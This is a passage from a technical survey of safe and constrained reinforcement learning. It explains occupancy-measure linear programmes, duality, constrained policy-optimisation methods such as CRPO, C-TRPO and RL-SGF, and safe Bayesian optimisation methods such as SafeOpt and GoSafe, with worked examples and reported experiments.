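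Instability could also produce a poor policy, even without a local optimum. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, attribute poor training performance to unstable behaviour near the constraint boundary. Their method rewards the agent for staying within the limit and gradually increases the penalty as the policy approaches it. If this explanation is right for a given task, the policy should keep changing between updates late in training instead of settling. Better results from a smoother penalty would then be evidence of a problem with the update rule, not of separate safe regions.

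### Do large networks avoid the traps?

Theory gives some reason to expect fewer traps in large networks. In supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) studies when all networks with an error below a given level form one connected set. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) proves that all policies with at least a given return form a connected set if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the action probabilities can be set separately in each state.

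The proof mixes the occupancy measures of two policies. Let $\mu_1(s)$ and $\mu_2(s)$ be the frequencies with which policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ visit state $s$. The mixed policy is

$$\pi_\alpha(a|s)=\frac{\alpha\,\mu_1(s)\,\pi_1(a|s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_2(s)\,\pi_2(a|s)}{\alpha\,\mu_1(s)+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_2(s)}.$$

Suppose one policy spends 10% of its steps at a junction and always turns left, while the other spends 30% there and always turns right. The halfway policy turns left with probability $0.1/(0.1+0.3)=25\%$, not 50%. Weighting each policy's action by how often it visits the junction makes the halfway policy's long-run average reward the midpoint of the two policies' average rewards.

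Zeng and colleagues study reward alone, but the path they construct between two policies doesn't depend on the reward function, so the same path works for every cost at once. If both policies meet all the limits on expected cost, so does every mixture of them along the path. Under the proof's assumptions, the feasible set is therefore connected, however many such limits there are. The return also changes steadily along the path, so any feasible policy worse than the best feasible one has a slightly better feasible policy nearby. Poor local optima therefore can't occur under the same assumptions.

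This argument doesn't apply to the ring and strip because two parameters can't represent all the mixtures. A large enough network can, and Zeng and colleagues extend their connectedness result to networks whose first layer has at least twice as many units as there are states. For a robot with ten sensors that each have ten possible readings, that means at least 20 billion units. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about the networks used in the experiments above, though practical networks may still behave well for reasons it doesn't cover.

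A larger network may not be enough, either. Zeng and colleagues consider policies that assign a separate probability to each of a finite set of actions. Such a policy can pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time without ever hitting it. Robot controllers commonly choose continuous actions from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. The mixture of left and right has two peaks, so a wider network that still outputs a normal distribution couldn't represent it.

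The proof also assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state. A policy that keeps a car parked doesn't do this, so the assumption excludes cases in which caution leaves the learner without data. The theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state either. Zeng and colleagues note that partial observation can make connected sets disconnected in a standard linear control problem, and they leave the corresponding question for reinforcement learning open.

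Finally, a connected set doesn't guarantee that a gradient method will make progress. In Zeng and colleagues' example of a reward shaped like a volcano, the points above any given height form a connected set, but the gradient is zero at the bottom of the crater. In the network version of their theorem, the return along the path to a better policy never falls below its starting value, but it may be constant at first. Where it is constant, a learner would have a safe way to improve but no gradient to follow.

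## Can a learner provably reach the best constrained policy, and stay safe on the way?

Linear programming can solve a small CMDP with known dynamics, and it has no poor local optima. Several learning algorithms extend this result to unknown dynamics, but they need strong assumptions about which policies the learner can represent. Staying safe throughout training is harder still, and the methods that guarantee both safety and the global optimum do so only for small or idealised problems.

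### Optimising visit frequencies instead of parameters

Let $\rho(s,a)$ be a policy's occupancy measure, scaled so that its entries sum to 1. The return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies, divided by $1-\gamma$, and every cost has the same form. We can therefore search over $\rho$ instead of the parameters $\theta$:

$$\max_{\rho\ge0}\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)C_i(s,a)\le d_i\;\text{ for every } i.$$

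Not every list of frequencies is possible, because a car can be at a junction only as often as it arrives there. If $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$ and $P(s'|s,a)$ the probability of moving there, $\rho$ must also satisfy

$$\sum_a\rho(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

All of these expressions are linear in $\rho$, so the problem is a linear programme. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) builds a safe learning algorithm on it. The possible values of $\rho$ form a convex body with flat sides, and each cost limit makes another flat cut, which leaves the set convex. The straight line from any feasible $\rho$ to the best one therefore stays feasible, and the return rises steadily along it, so every local optimum is global. To turn the solution back into a policy, we divide each entry by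 the total for its state: $\pi(a|s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$.

As an example, take a problem with one state that ends after one action. The agent has three actions, and the limit on each of the two costs is 1.

| Action | Reward | First cost | Second cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always choosing A breaks the first limit and always choosing B breaks the second, so the best deterministic policy is C, which earns 0. A random policy can choose A and B with probability up to 1/4 each. Choosing both at that maximum, and C the other half of the time, gives an expected return of 5 with both expected costs exactly at their limits.

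Two limits can make the agent mix three actions in one state, and in general $m$ limits require at most $m$ actions beyond one per state, counted across all states. A linear programme with a solution has one at a corner, where the number of positive entries is at most the number of equations and limits. Here there is one equation per state, plus the $m$ cost limits. A policy that visits every state needs at least one action in each, which leaves at most $m$ additional actions.

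The programme can be too large to solve. For a robot with ten sensors, ten possible readings per sensor and five actions, it has 50 billion unknowns. Solving it also requires the transition probabilities, which a learner doesn't know at the start.

The argument also requires each constraint to limit an expected sum. Suppose instead that the average cost over the worst 5% of trips must not exceed 4. One policy costs exactly 4 on every trip. Another costs 10 on 2% of trips and nothing on the rest, so its worst 5% also average 4. If the agent tosses a coin before each trip to choose between them, 1% of trips cost 10 and 50% cost 4, so the worst 5% average 5.2. Both policies are feasible but their mixture is not, so the feasible set is not convex.

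### Why the right multipliers give the right return

The Lagrangian method is closely related to this programme. For any fixed multipliers, the highest achievable weighted score is at least the return of the best feasible policy, because a feasible policy incurs no net penalty. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimise this highest score. The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best feasible return.

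Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for a CMDP over all random policies. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition).

Their proof uses the best return as a function of the limits. In the three-action example, let both limits be $d$. The best policy then chooses A and B with probability $d/4$ each and earns $5d$, until the return reaches its maximum of 10 at $d=2$. This function is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, and the same is true in any CMDP. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different sets of limits gives the occupancy measure of a policy that meets the averaged limits and earns the averaged return. The best policy for the averaged limits therefore earns at least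 that much.

At every interior point of a concave graph, some straight line touches the graph and never falls below it. The multipliers are the slopes of this line. At $d=1$, raising both limits by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the return, which corresponds to a multiplier of 2.5 for each constraint. With these multipliers, every action has a weighted score of 5, which equals the best feasible return.

If we allow only deterministic policies, the best return is 0 for every $d$ below 4 and jumps to 10 at $d=4$, so its graph isn't concave. The dual optimum at $d=1$ is still 5, because some single action always achieves the highest weighted score. But no feasible deterministic policy earns more than 0 there, so the gap is now 5.

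*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that, because the duality gap is zero, constrained learning seems no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. However, the right multipliers may not single out a policy, as with the shortcut and the long way round. Ordinary learning with a neural network also has no general guarantee of reaching the highest weighted score.

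Paternain and colleagues handle the second difficulty by assumption. Their algorithm alternates between training a policy on the weighted score and adjusting the multipliers according to the measured costs. They prove that the dual value comes close to the best feasible return if the training step always gets within a fixed distance of the highest score. The proof therefore assumes that local optima do not leave the policy far below that score.

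### What a limited policy class loses

A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the network gives action probabilities that differ from it by at most $\epsilon$ in every state, adding up the absolute differences over actions. Paternain and colleagues then show that the network's dual optimum $D_\theta$ satisfies

$$J^\star-\big(B_0+\|\nu\|_1B\big)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;D_\theta\;\le\;J^\star.$$

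Here $J^\star$ is the best feasible return over all policies, $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and costs per step, and $\|\nu\|_1$ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. If $B_0$, $B$ and $\|\nu\|_1$ are all 1, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the loss is at most 2, compared with a maximum possible return of 100.

This bounds the dual optimum, which may exceed the return of every feasible policy in the network's class. With deterministic policies in the three-action example, the dual optimum is 5 but the best feasible return is 0. Paternain and colleagues also concede that common networks often fail the condition on $\epsilon$, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

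In their experiment, an agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter route led over an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm maximised the weighted score, the duality gap effectively vanished. When the agent took a single policy-gradient step between multiplier updates, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. The researchers then forced groups of neighbouring cells to share one rule. The gap grew with the size of the groups, and when they were very large the agent couldn't learn a successful policy. The experiment confirms the theory on a grid small enough to solve exactly with little computation, but doesn't test it at the scale of a robot.

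### Joining two feasible policies

Mixing occupancy measures also connects any two feasible policies by a feasible path, as the result of Zeng and colleagues implied. But their proof assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state, so it doesn't cover a car that can park and stay parked.

With discounted sums and finitely many states, the path exists without that assumption. A parked car never reaches the ring road, so we can gradually change its rule for driving there to match that of a better policy without affecting the return or any of the costs. We can then gradually mix the two policies' occupancy measures, so that the car uses the ring road more and more often.

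Limiting which policies the agent can represent may remove the feasible path between two policies. In the three-action example, suppose a third limit forbids choosing C more than 80% of the time, and the policy can mix only two actions. Mixing A and B always breaks a cost limit, so every feasible policy mixes C with either A or B, choosing C 75% to 80% of the time. These policies form two groups, and the agent would have to pass through an infeasible policy to get from one to the other. The best return in each group is 2.5.

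If the policy can mix all three actions, the agent can shift probability from A to B while keeping C at 75%, which stays within all three limits. It can also keep A at 25% and raise B to 25%, which doubles the return to 5. In this example, adding parameters connects the two groups and makes the best policy available.

### Switching between the return and the constraints

*CRPO* (constraint-rectified policy optimization; Xu, Lang and Lan, 2021) reaches the global optimum without multipliers. Before each update, the learner checks all its estimated costs. If every cost is at most $d_i+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small tolerance, the learner takes an ordinary step to raise the return and adds the current policy to a list. Otherwise, it picks any violated constraint and takes a step to lower that cost alone. At the end, it draws one policy at random from the list.

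The three-action example shows why this works. Natural-gradient updates change the logarithm of each action's probability in proportion to its reward or cost, before rescaling. A step to raise the return increases the log-odds of A against C by 10 units, and a step to reduce the first cost lowers them by 4. To keep these log-odds steady, the learner needs 2.5 cost steps for every return step, and the same ratio applies to B and the second cost. These ratios equal the multipliers of 2.5 from the dual problem, and the learner reaches them by reacting to violations.

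With equal starting probabilities, a step size of 0.02 and no tolerance, the first 18 updates lower the costs until both are within their limits. After that, about one update in six raises the return. The return fluctuates around 5, and neither cost rises above about 1.1.

For a table of action probabilities, with finite numbers of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, Xu and colleagues prove that after $T$ updates the chosen policy's expected shortfall in return and its expected violation of each limit are both at most a constant times

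$$\frac{\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T}.$$

The result holds with high probability from any starting policy, feasible or not. For 100 state-action pairs and $\gamma=0.99$, the expression itself falls to 1 only after $10^8$ updates. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many updates. The learner also has to evaluate each policy more accurately, so it needs about 10,000 times as many evaluation steps in total.

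CRPO's guarantee doesn't cover the last policy, which may exceed a limit if the final update raised the return. The guarantee on return applies only to the average over the list. The guarantee on costs is stronger because every policy on the list passed the check, so each one exceeds a limit by at most the tolerance plus the estimation error. The learner also runs policies that are not on the list, which have no such bound, so CRPO is not a method for safe exploration.

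Xu and colleagues extend the result to softmax policies with a two-layer network of width $m$. This adds an error of order $m^{-1/8}$, so halving that error requires a network 256 times as wide. The proof also requires assumptions about how the features vary and how well a very wide network can represent the value functions. The result does apply to the global optimum, but it offers little assurance for a network of ordinary width.

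Natural-gradient methods with multipliers have similar guarantees. Xu and colleagues compare CRPO with one such method, which Ding and colleagues analysed in 2020 under Slater's condition. With function approximation, that method's shortfall in return shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, as CRPO's does, but its bound on the violation shrinks only as $1/T^{1/4}$. Cutting that bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many updates, compared with 100 times for CRPO. These are upper limits on the error, so a slower rate doesn't prove that the method is slower in practice. As with CRPO, this kind of convergence doesn't limit how far individual policies swing during training.

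Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two standard control tasks with two constraints each, using ten seeds. CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits. A multiplier method with the same policy optimiser, run with the best multiplier step size they found, also ended with feasible policies, but its costs tended to be too low or too high during training and it earned less reward. Yao and colleagues got much worse results from a modified CRPO, but their version used multipliers and selected constraints differently, so the two results don't contradict each other.

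### A barrier inside the trust region

Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO) is designed to keep every policy safe by changing how the trust region measures distance. Milosevic and colleagues add a term for each cost to the usual KL divergence. This term rises steeply as the new policy's cost approaches its limit, and policies that exceed a limit are infinitely far away, so a trust region of any finite size contains only safe policies.

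Methods that subtract such a barrier from the return usually end at a policy some distance inside the limits, because the barrier also lowers the score of the best policy. C-TRPO leaves the return unchanged, and its barrier slows the learner's approach to a limit without preventing it.

In the local approximation, the Fisher matrix $H$ becomes

$$H+\sum_i\beta_i\,\phi''(u_i)\,b_ib_i^{\top},$$

where $u_i$ is the slack, $b_i$ the cost gradient, $\beta_i$ the strength of the barrier and $\phi$ its shape. Milosevic and colleagues use $\phi(u)=u\log u$, so $\phi''(u)=1/u$. As the slack shrinks, the same trust region allows less and less movement in the direction that changes the cost.

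In the earlier example, $g=(1,0)$, $b=(1,1)$, the slack is 0.2, $H$ is the identity and the trust region has radius 1. With $\beta=1$, C-TRPO proposes the step $(0.74,-0.62)$, which gains 0.74 and raises the cost by 0.12, whereas CPO gains 0.80 and uses all the slack. At a slack of 0.02, C-TRPO's step runs almost parallel to the boundary, so it raises the cost by only 0.014 and still gains 0.71.

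The approximation is less reliable with two opposing constraints. If we add $b_2=(1,-1)$ with the same slack of 0.2, the matrix becomes 11 times the identity and the proposed step is $(0.30,0)$. This step would raise both costs by 0.30 and break both limits. The full barrier is infinite at that point, so C-TRPO's line search has to shorten the step.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised learner that starts safe stays safe, and that its return converges to that of the best feasible policy. They replace the separate updates with a continuous flow and assume exact gradients and a parametrisation that can represent every policy without degenerate points. If several policies tie for best, the flow converges to the one closest to the starting policy in the new distance, and that policy has as few constraints as possible exactly at their limits. The theorem covers the policy that the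 flow approaches, not an average, but it gives no rate of convergence.

None of these guarantees fully holds for the practical algorithm. The new distance depends on the expected cost of a policy that hasn't run yet, so C-TRPO estimates that cost from the current policy's trips. Errors in the estimate can take the learner out of the safe set, where the distance is undefined, and C-TRPO then takes recovery steps that only lower the cost. It resumes normal updates once the cost falls to 80% of the limit, because a learner that starts unsafe can otherwise get stuck at the boundary. Milosevic and colleagues leave the algorithm's behaviour with finite samples to future work.

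C-TRPO was tested against nine other algorithms on eight robot tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. Its return was competitive with the best, and its final policies were within the limit on average, unlike those of CPO. Its total violation over training was clearly lower than that of the other high-return methods and about the same as PCPO's. A penalty method called P3O had even lower violations, but it stayed well below the limit and had a lower return. C-TRPO therefore looks like a better compromise than CPO, but its policies still broke limits during training.

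### Safe steps with a finite number of trips

RL-SGF, which stands for Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Gradient Flow, has a safety guarantee that allows for sampling error. In Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the authors consider one constraint and choose each step by solving

$$\max_x\;g^{\top}x-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h}\quad\text{subject to}\quad b^{\top}x+\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h}\le\alpha h\,u.$$

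Here $u$ is the slack, $h$ sets the step size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the slack one step may use. The quadratic term in the constraint is the main difference from CPO. If the cost gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the true cost rises by at most $b^{\top}x+L\|x\|^2/2$. When $h$ is below $1/L$, the constraint overestimates this rise, so the next policy keeps at least a fraction $1-\alpha h$ of the slack.

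Suppose the cost is $\theta^2$, the limit is 1 and the learner is at $\theta=0.5$, which leaves a slack of 0.75. Without a trust region, a linear model of the cost allows a step of 0.75, which raises the true cost to 1.56. With $h=0.4$ and $\alpha=1$, RL-SGF allows a step of at most 0.23, which raises the cost to 0.54.

Each update can reach only the policies in a ball that contains the current policy, and every policy in the ball is safe. With exact gradients, RL-SGF therefore stays in the safe region where it starts, even if a nearby safe region contains much better policies. Mestres and colleagues prove only that it converges to a KKT point. With estimated gradients, at least one policy in a long enough run comes close to a KKT point, and using more episodes per update brings it closer.

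They also calculate how many trips it takes to make the next policy safe with a chosen probability. The number grows with the inverse square of a margin that depends on the slack and the step length. If the constraint reduces the reward the learner can get, the learner usually ends up near a KKT point where the constraint is at its limit. Slack and step length both shrink to zero near such a point, so the required number of trips grows without bound.

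The probability also applies to each update separately. If each update has a 0.1% chance of failure, the guarantee is uninformative over 1,500 updates, because the chances add up to more than 100%. Keeping the total to 1% requires a chance of at most 1 in 150,000 per update. The number of trips grows only logarithmically as the allowed chance shrinks, so this takes at most two thirds more trips for the same margin.

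In the tests, an agent had to reach a target among five obstacles, either by choosing its velocity directly or by steering a simulated two-wheeled robot. The table gives the average return over the last 100 updates and the share of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit. Each result is an average over five seeds.

| Method | Direct velocity: return | Safe policies | Robot: return | Safe policies |
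|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier starting at 0 | −53.0 | 26.7% | −60.5 | 2.2% |
| Multiplier starting at 4 | −55.5 | 85.4% | −60.7 | 83.3% |
| CPO | −41.3 | 99.88% | −61.5 | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −40.0 | 99.96% | −48.0 | 99.83% |

In the velocity task, the percentages correspond to about 3 unsafe policies out of 7,500 for RL-SGF and 9 for CPO, so the two differed little in safety, and RL-SGF's advantage was in the robot's return. CPO used the identity matrix instead of the Fisher matrix here, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The robot's starting policy was usually unsafe, so the task mainly tested recovery. In a separate test, RL-SGF had no violations with 400 trips per update, and fewer than 0.4% of its policies were unsafe even with 10. Mestres and colleagues suggest that their formula overestimates the number of trips this task needs.

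A related method, Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), raises the return and lowers the risk in the same update. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) first merges all the constraints into one measure of future risk. If the direction that raises the return would also raise the risk, CCPO removes the conflicting part from each gradient and combines what remains. For two unit gradients 120 degrees apart, the combined step improves both objectives. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, nothing remains and the policy stops changing.

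The proof shows that, with exact gradients and a sufficiently small step size, the policy reaches a region of low risk in a bounded number of updates and then approaches a stationary point, which may be far from the global optimum. The first policies may be unsafe even though risk later falls. But in an emergency-braking problem simple enough for Hao and colleagues to calculate the optimum, CCPO was feasible in every state they tested and came within 1.05% of the optimum on average.

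### Starting from a policy known to be safe

In small problems, a learner can reach the global optimum and stay safe during training if it starts with enough knowledge. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) assume finite states and actions and episodes of a fixed length. The learner must also know one policy that meets every limit with some margin, and that policy's costs. Their method, CSTRL, can balance several rewards, but with a single reward its measure of error is the ordinary shortfall in return.

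CSTRL counts how often it has tried each action in each state and derives ranges that very probably contain the true rewards, costs and transition probabilities. It assumes rewards are at the high end of their ranges, which favours uncertain actions. It then finds a candidate policy that would be safe if costs were at the low end of their ranges, and checks whether that policy would still be safe if they were at the high end.

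If the candidate might exceed a limit, the learner randomises. Let $d$ be the limit, $c_0$ the cost of the known safe policy and $U$ the highest plausible cost of the candidate. At the start of the trip, the learner chooses the safe policy with probability

$$\psi=\frac{U-d}{U-c_0}$$

and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost is then at most $\psi c_0+(1-\psi)U=d$. With several constraints, CSTRL uses the largest of the probabilities they require.

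Suppose a trip has 50 steps, each costing up to 1, the limit on the expected cost is 10, and the safe policy costs 4. At the start the learner knows nothing else, so $U=50$ and $\psi=0.87$. On the first trip, it follows the safe policy with probability 87% and chooses its actions at random with probability 13%. This meets the limit, but most engineers would not consider the random trip safe.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy executed during training violates the constraints. By the calculation above, this holds if the coin toss counts as part of the policy, but the candidate that the coin selects may itself exceed the limit for the whole trip. The pessimistic costs allow for sampling error, so it doesn't undermine the guarantee.

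The shortfall in return shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of episodes. This holds for a single policy derived from the average of the occupancy measures, so the learner doesn't have to draw a policy at random at the end. The printed algorithm calculates that average with the true transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know, so a practical version would have to estimate the average.

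How quickly the method learns depends heavily on the safe policy's slack, because a safe policy close to the limit leaves little room to try anything else. In the 50-step example, part of the bound contains the factor $(50/6)^2\approx69$. If the safe policy's cost were 9 instead of 4, the slack would fall from 6 to 1 and the factor would rise to 2,500.

If the learner knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can run that policy repeatedly to estimate them. In the example with two constraints, a million planned episodes and a 1% chance of error, the stopping rule ends this estimation after about 6,400 episodes if the measured slack is 6 for both constraints. If the learner doesn't know a safe policy, Li and colleagues can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant, however long training lasts.

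### Learning from logged data

A learner that uses only recorded trips takes no risks during training, but it cannot check a promising policy before deployment. CORMA, the sequence model by Ni and colleagues, is one such learner. It predicts each action from the recent history, a target for the remaining reward and the remaining budget for every cost. After each step, it subtracts the reward from the target and each cost from its budget. Because the budgets are inputs, users can change them without retraining the model.

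A target reward that is too high for the budgets leads the model to exceed them. CORMA trains a separate network for each constraint to predict a distribution over the reward achievable within that constraint's budget. Another network assigns a weight to each distribution, and CORMA multiplies the weighted distributions together to get one distribution for the target.

This combination is a compromise, so the strictest constraint doesn't necessarily set the target. Suppose the speed budget allows a predicted reward of 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and the energy budget allows 50 with a standard deviation of 5. With equal weights, the combined prediction has a mean of 56, which is probably too high for the energy budget. The weighting network can reduce the problem by giving energy more weight, but only if it has learned when to do so.

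Ni and colleagues focus on combinations of budgets that don't occur in the data. In their tests, an earlier model, the Constrained Decision Transformer, severely violated its limits when several budgets changed together. Replacing its architecture with Mamba, a faster sequence model, helped but did not keep all the costs within their limits. They report that CORMA handles new combinations better than other methods for logged data and chooses actions in 37% less time than transformer-based models. These results are experimental, and CORMA is not guaranteed to reach the best policy or stay within the limits.

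In the three-action example, every trip that earns a reward has a cost of 4 on one of the two measures, so no recorded trip earns anything within budgets of 1 and 1. A model that treats the budgets as limits on each trip would always choose C and earn 0. It would rule out the policy that earns 5, because that policy exceeds one of the budgets on half of its trips.

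## Can a learner cross between separate safe regions without an accident?

Methods that take small safe steps, such as RL-SGF, cannot leave the safe region where they start. To reach a better policy in another region, a learner has to skip the unsafe policies in between and try one far from anything it has tested. The main methods for doing this come from robotics, where engineers tune a few settings of a controller on a real machine in at most a few hundred trials. These methods fit a statistical model to the trials so far and use it, rather than a gradient, to choose the next policy.

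### Predicting whether an untested policy is safe

The usual model is a Gaussian process. For every policy $\theta$, it gives a predicted value $\mu(\theta)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(\theta)$ that measures the prediction's uncertainty. The engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two policies are correlated, and a length scale, which sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Near a tested policy, the prediction is close to the measured value and the uncertainty is small. As the distance from every tested policy grows, the prediction returns to a default, usually zero, and the uncertainty rises to its level before any tests.

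The learner fits one model to the return and one to the slack of each constraint. Before a trial, it calculates a pessimistic estimate of every slack,

$$l_i(\theta)=\mu_i(\theta)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma_i(\theta),$$

and treats the policy as safe only if $l_i(\theta)\ge0$ for every $i$. The multiplier $\sqrt\beta$ sets the level of confidence.

Suppose a car's policy has one setting and the learner has tested it at a single value. The lane slack there was 0.8 and the energy slack was 0.3, in units where the starting standard deviation is 1. The measurements have no noise. The table uses the common Matérn 3/2 kernel and a multiplier of 2, and gives distances in length scales.

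| Distance from the tested value | Lane: prediction | Lane: lower bound | Energy: prediction | Energy: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | −0.61 | 0.24 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.11 | −1.87 | 0.04 | −1.94 |

The learner could move up to 0.25 length scales in either direction with the lane limit alone, but only 0.09 with both limits, because the energy slack is smaller. The model predicts positive slack at every distance in the table, but beyond 0.09 its predictions are too uncertain to allow a trial.

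### SafeOpt with several constraints

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, use such bounds in a version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints. The original SafeOpt, published in 2015, required only that performance never fall below a threshold. The learner starts from at least one policy known to be safe. It assumes that no slack changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, and it extends the safe set $S$ after each trial:

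$$S_n=\bigcap_i\;\bigcup_{\theta\in S_{n-1}}\big\{\theta'\;:\;l_i(\theta)-L\|\theta-\theta'\|\ge0\big\}.$$

For example, if the lower bound on a slack is 0.6 and $L=2$, that constraint also holds for every policy within a distance of 0.3. Because of the intersection, a new policy must pass this test for every constraint, but the evidence can come from different neighbours. One tested policy may show that the new policy meets the lane limit, and another that it meets the energy limit.

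SafeOpt considers policies in the safe set that might have the highest return, or that might enlarge the set if their slack turns out to be large. Of these, it tries the policy with the widest confidence interval for the return or any slack. Early trials therefore tend to lie along the edge of the safe set, and later ones concentrate on the most promising policies. Each trial measures the return and every slack.

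Berkenkamp and colleagues prove two results for a finite set of candidate policies. With a probability the engineer chooses in advance, every policy SafeOpt tries during the whole search meets every constraint. With the same probability, after a finite number of trials its best policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it could safely reach from the start. The first result is stronger than the expected-cost guarantees of methods like CPO because it applies to each policy the robot runs. Getting within a small $\varepsilon$ can take many trials, because halving $\varepsilon$ more than quadruples the bound on their number.

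In a first test, SafeOpt tuned two controller gains for a quadrotor that had to move one metre sideways. The range of possible gains deliberately included some that would crash it. In 30 trials, SafeOpt found a smooth, fast controller and tried no unsafe gains. The only constraint was on performance, so the test didn't show how several constraints interact. In a second test, with a nonlinear controller and further constraints, SafeOpt again tried only safe settings, whereas a version without the safety constraint eventually tried an unsafe one.

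### A better setting that SafeOpt never tries

SafeOpt can escape a local optimum if a safe route leads away from it. In the connected version of the ring-and-strip example, a gradient method could stop in the worse piece, but SafeOpt would explore the whole set and find the best policy, given accurate enough measurements. In the split version, SafeOpt would explore only the piece where it started.

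*BOATS* (Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates both outcomes on invented functions of one setting. The paper is about gas turbines, where sound waves and the flame can reinforce each other until the pressure pulsations damage the engine. A controller can suppress the pulsations, but someone has to tune it without exceeding limits such as those on emissions. In the demonstration, where lower values of the objective are better, SafeOpt starts near a poor minimum at a setting of about 2. It reaches a better minimum near 7.5, which a method that follows the local gradient would have missed.

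The researchers then changed the constraint so that only settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 were safe. The best setting, 14, was now in the upper interval. SafeOpt again found the minimum near 7.5 but never tried 14. By the paper's formula, the objective is about 101 at 7.5 and about −155 at 14, so missing 14 made the result much worse.

SafeOpt measures the slack falling to zero near 9 and has no data beyond that point. Past the last trial, its model's estimate returns to the default with a wide confidence interval, so the lower bound stays negative. More trials between 0.5 and 9 wouldn't change this. Dharmaputra and colleagues note that SafeOpt could have found the best setting if its initial safe set had included a point near it, and they expect the same situation to arise in real experiments.

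### GoSafe: interrupting a trial

SafeOpt assumes that a trial cannot be stopped once it starts. An operator can usually stop a robot before an accident, and GoSafe, by Baumann and colleagues, automates this. GoSafe requires constraints that apply at every moment, such as a minimum distance from a wall, and defines a trial's slack as the smallest slack at any moment in it. The learner must also observe the robot's state during the trial.

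GoSafe records which policies are safe from which starting states, and it explores in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it has found the best policy in the connected safe region.
2. It starts trials from other states, using only combinations of state and policy that it can already show to be safe. It thereby learns a larger set of states from which some known policy, a backup policy, keeps the robot safe.
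3. It tries policies that might be unsafe. If the robot reaches the border of the set of states with a known backup, that backup takes over for the rest of the trial.

If a stage 3 trial finishes without intervention, the policy was safe, and GoSafe returns to the first two stages to explore around it. Otherwise GoSafe sets the policy aside, although it might have been safe, and reconsiders it later if it has found more states with a known backup. Stage 2 has to come before stage 3 because, with few known backups, GoSafe would interrupt almost every uncertain trial.

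Suppose a car has always passed an obstacle on the left, and the learner now tries a policy that passes on the right. The backup is full braking, which stops the car from its usual speed in 10 metres. If the new policy has steered clear of the obstacle by the time the car is 10 metres away, the backup never takes over and the learner has found a new safe region. If the car is still heading for the obstacle at that point, the backup brakes and the car stops in time. The learner never has to run the policies in between, which would hit the obstacle.

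Baumann and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, GoSafe violates no constraint at any moment of any trial, including interrupted trials. A second theorem states that GoSafe comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy it can reach by repeating these stages. It finds the global optimum if the best policy's path stays away from the border of the largest set of states that GoSafe can safely learn throughout the trial. For example, a car that swerves only 6 metres from an obstacle may pass it safely and save time, but the brakes take over at 10 metres on every attempt, so GoSafe never finds the best policy if that policy swerves this late.

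### Two gains on a real pendulum

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright. GoSafe tuned two gains, one for the angle of the pole and one for the angle of the arm. Both angles had to stay within 90 degrees of the centre. They combined the two limits into one constraint by taking the smallest distance to either limit at any moment in the trial.

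Taking the minimum is no less safe, but it hides which limit is closest. It can also produce a kink where the closest limit changes, and strictly speaking, the kernel they used excludes kinks. Their theorems allow any number of separate constraints, but this experiment had only one constraint model.

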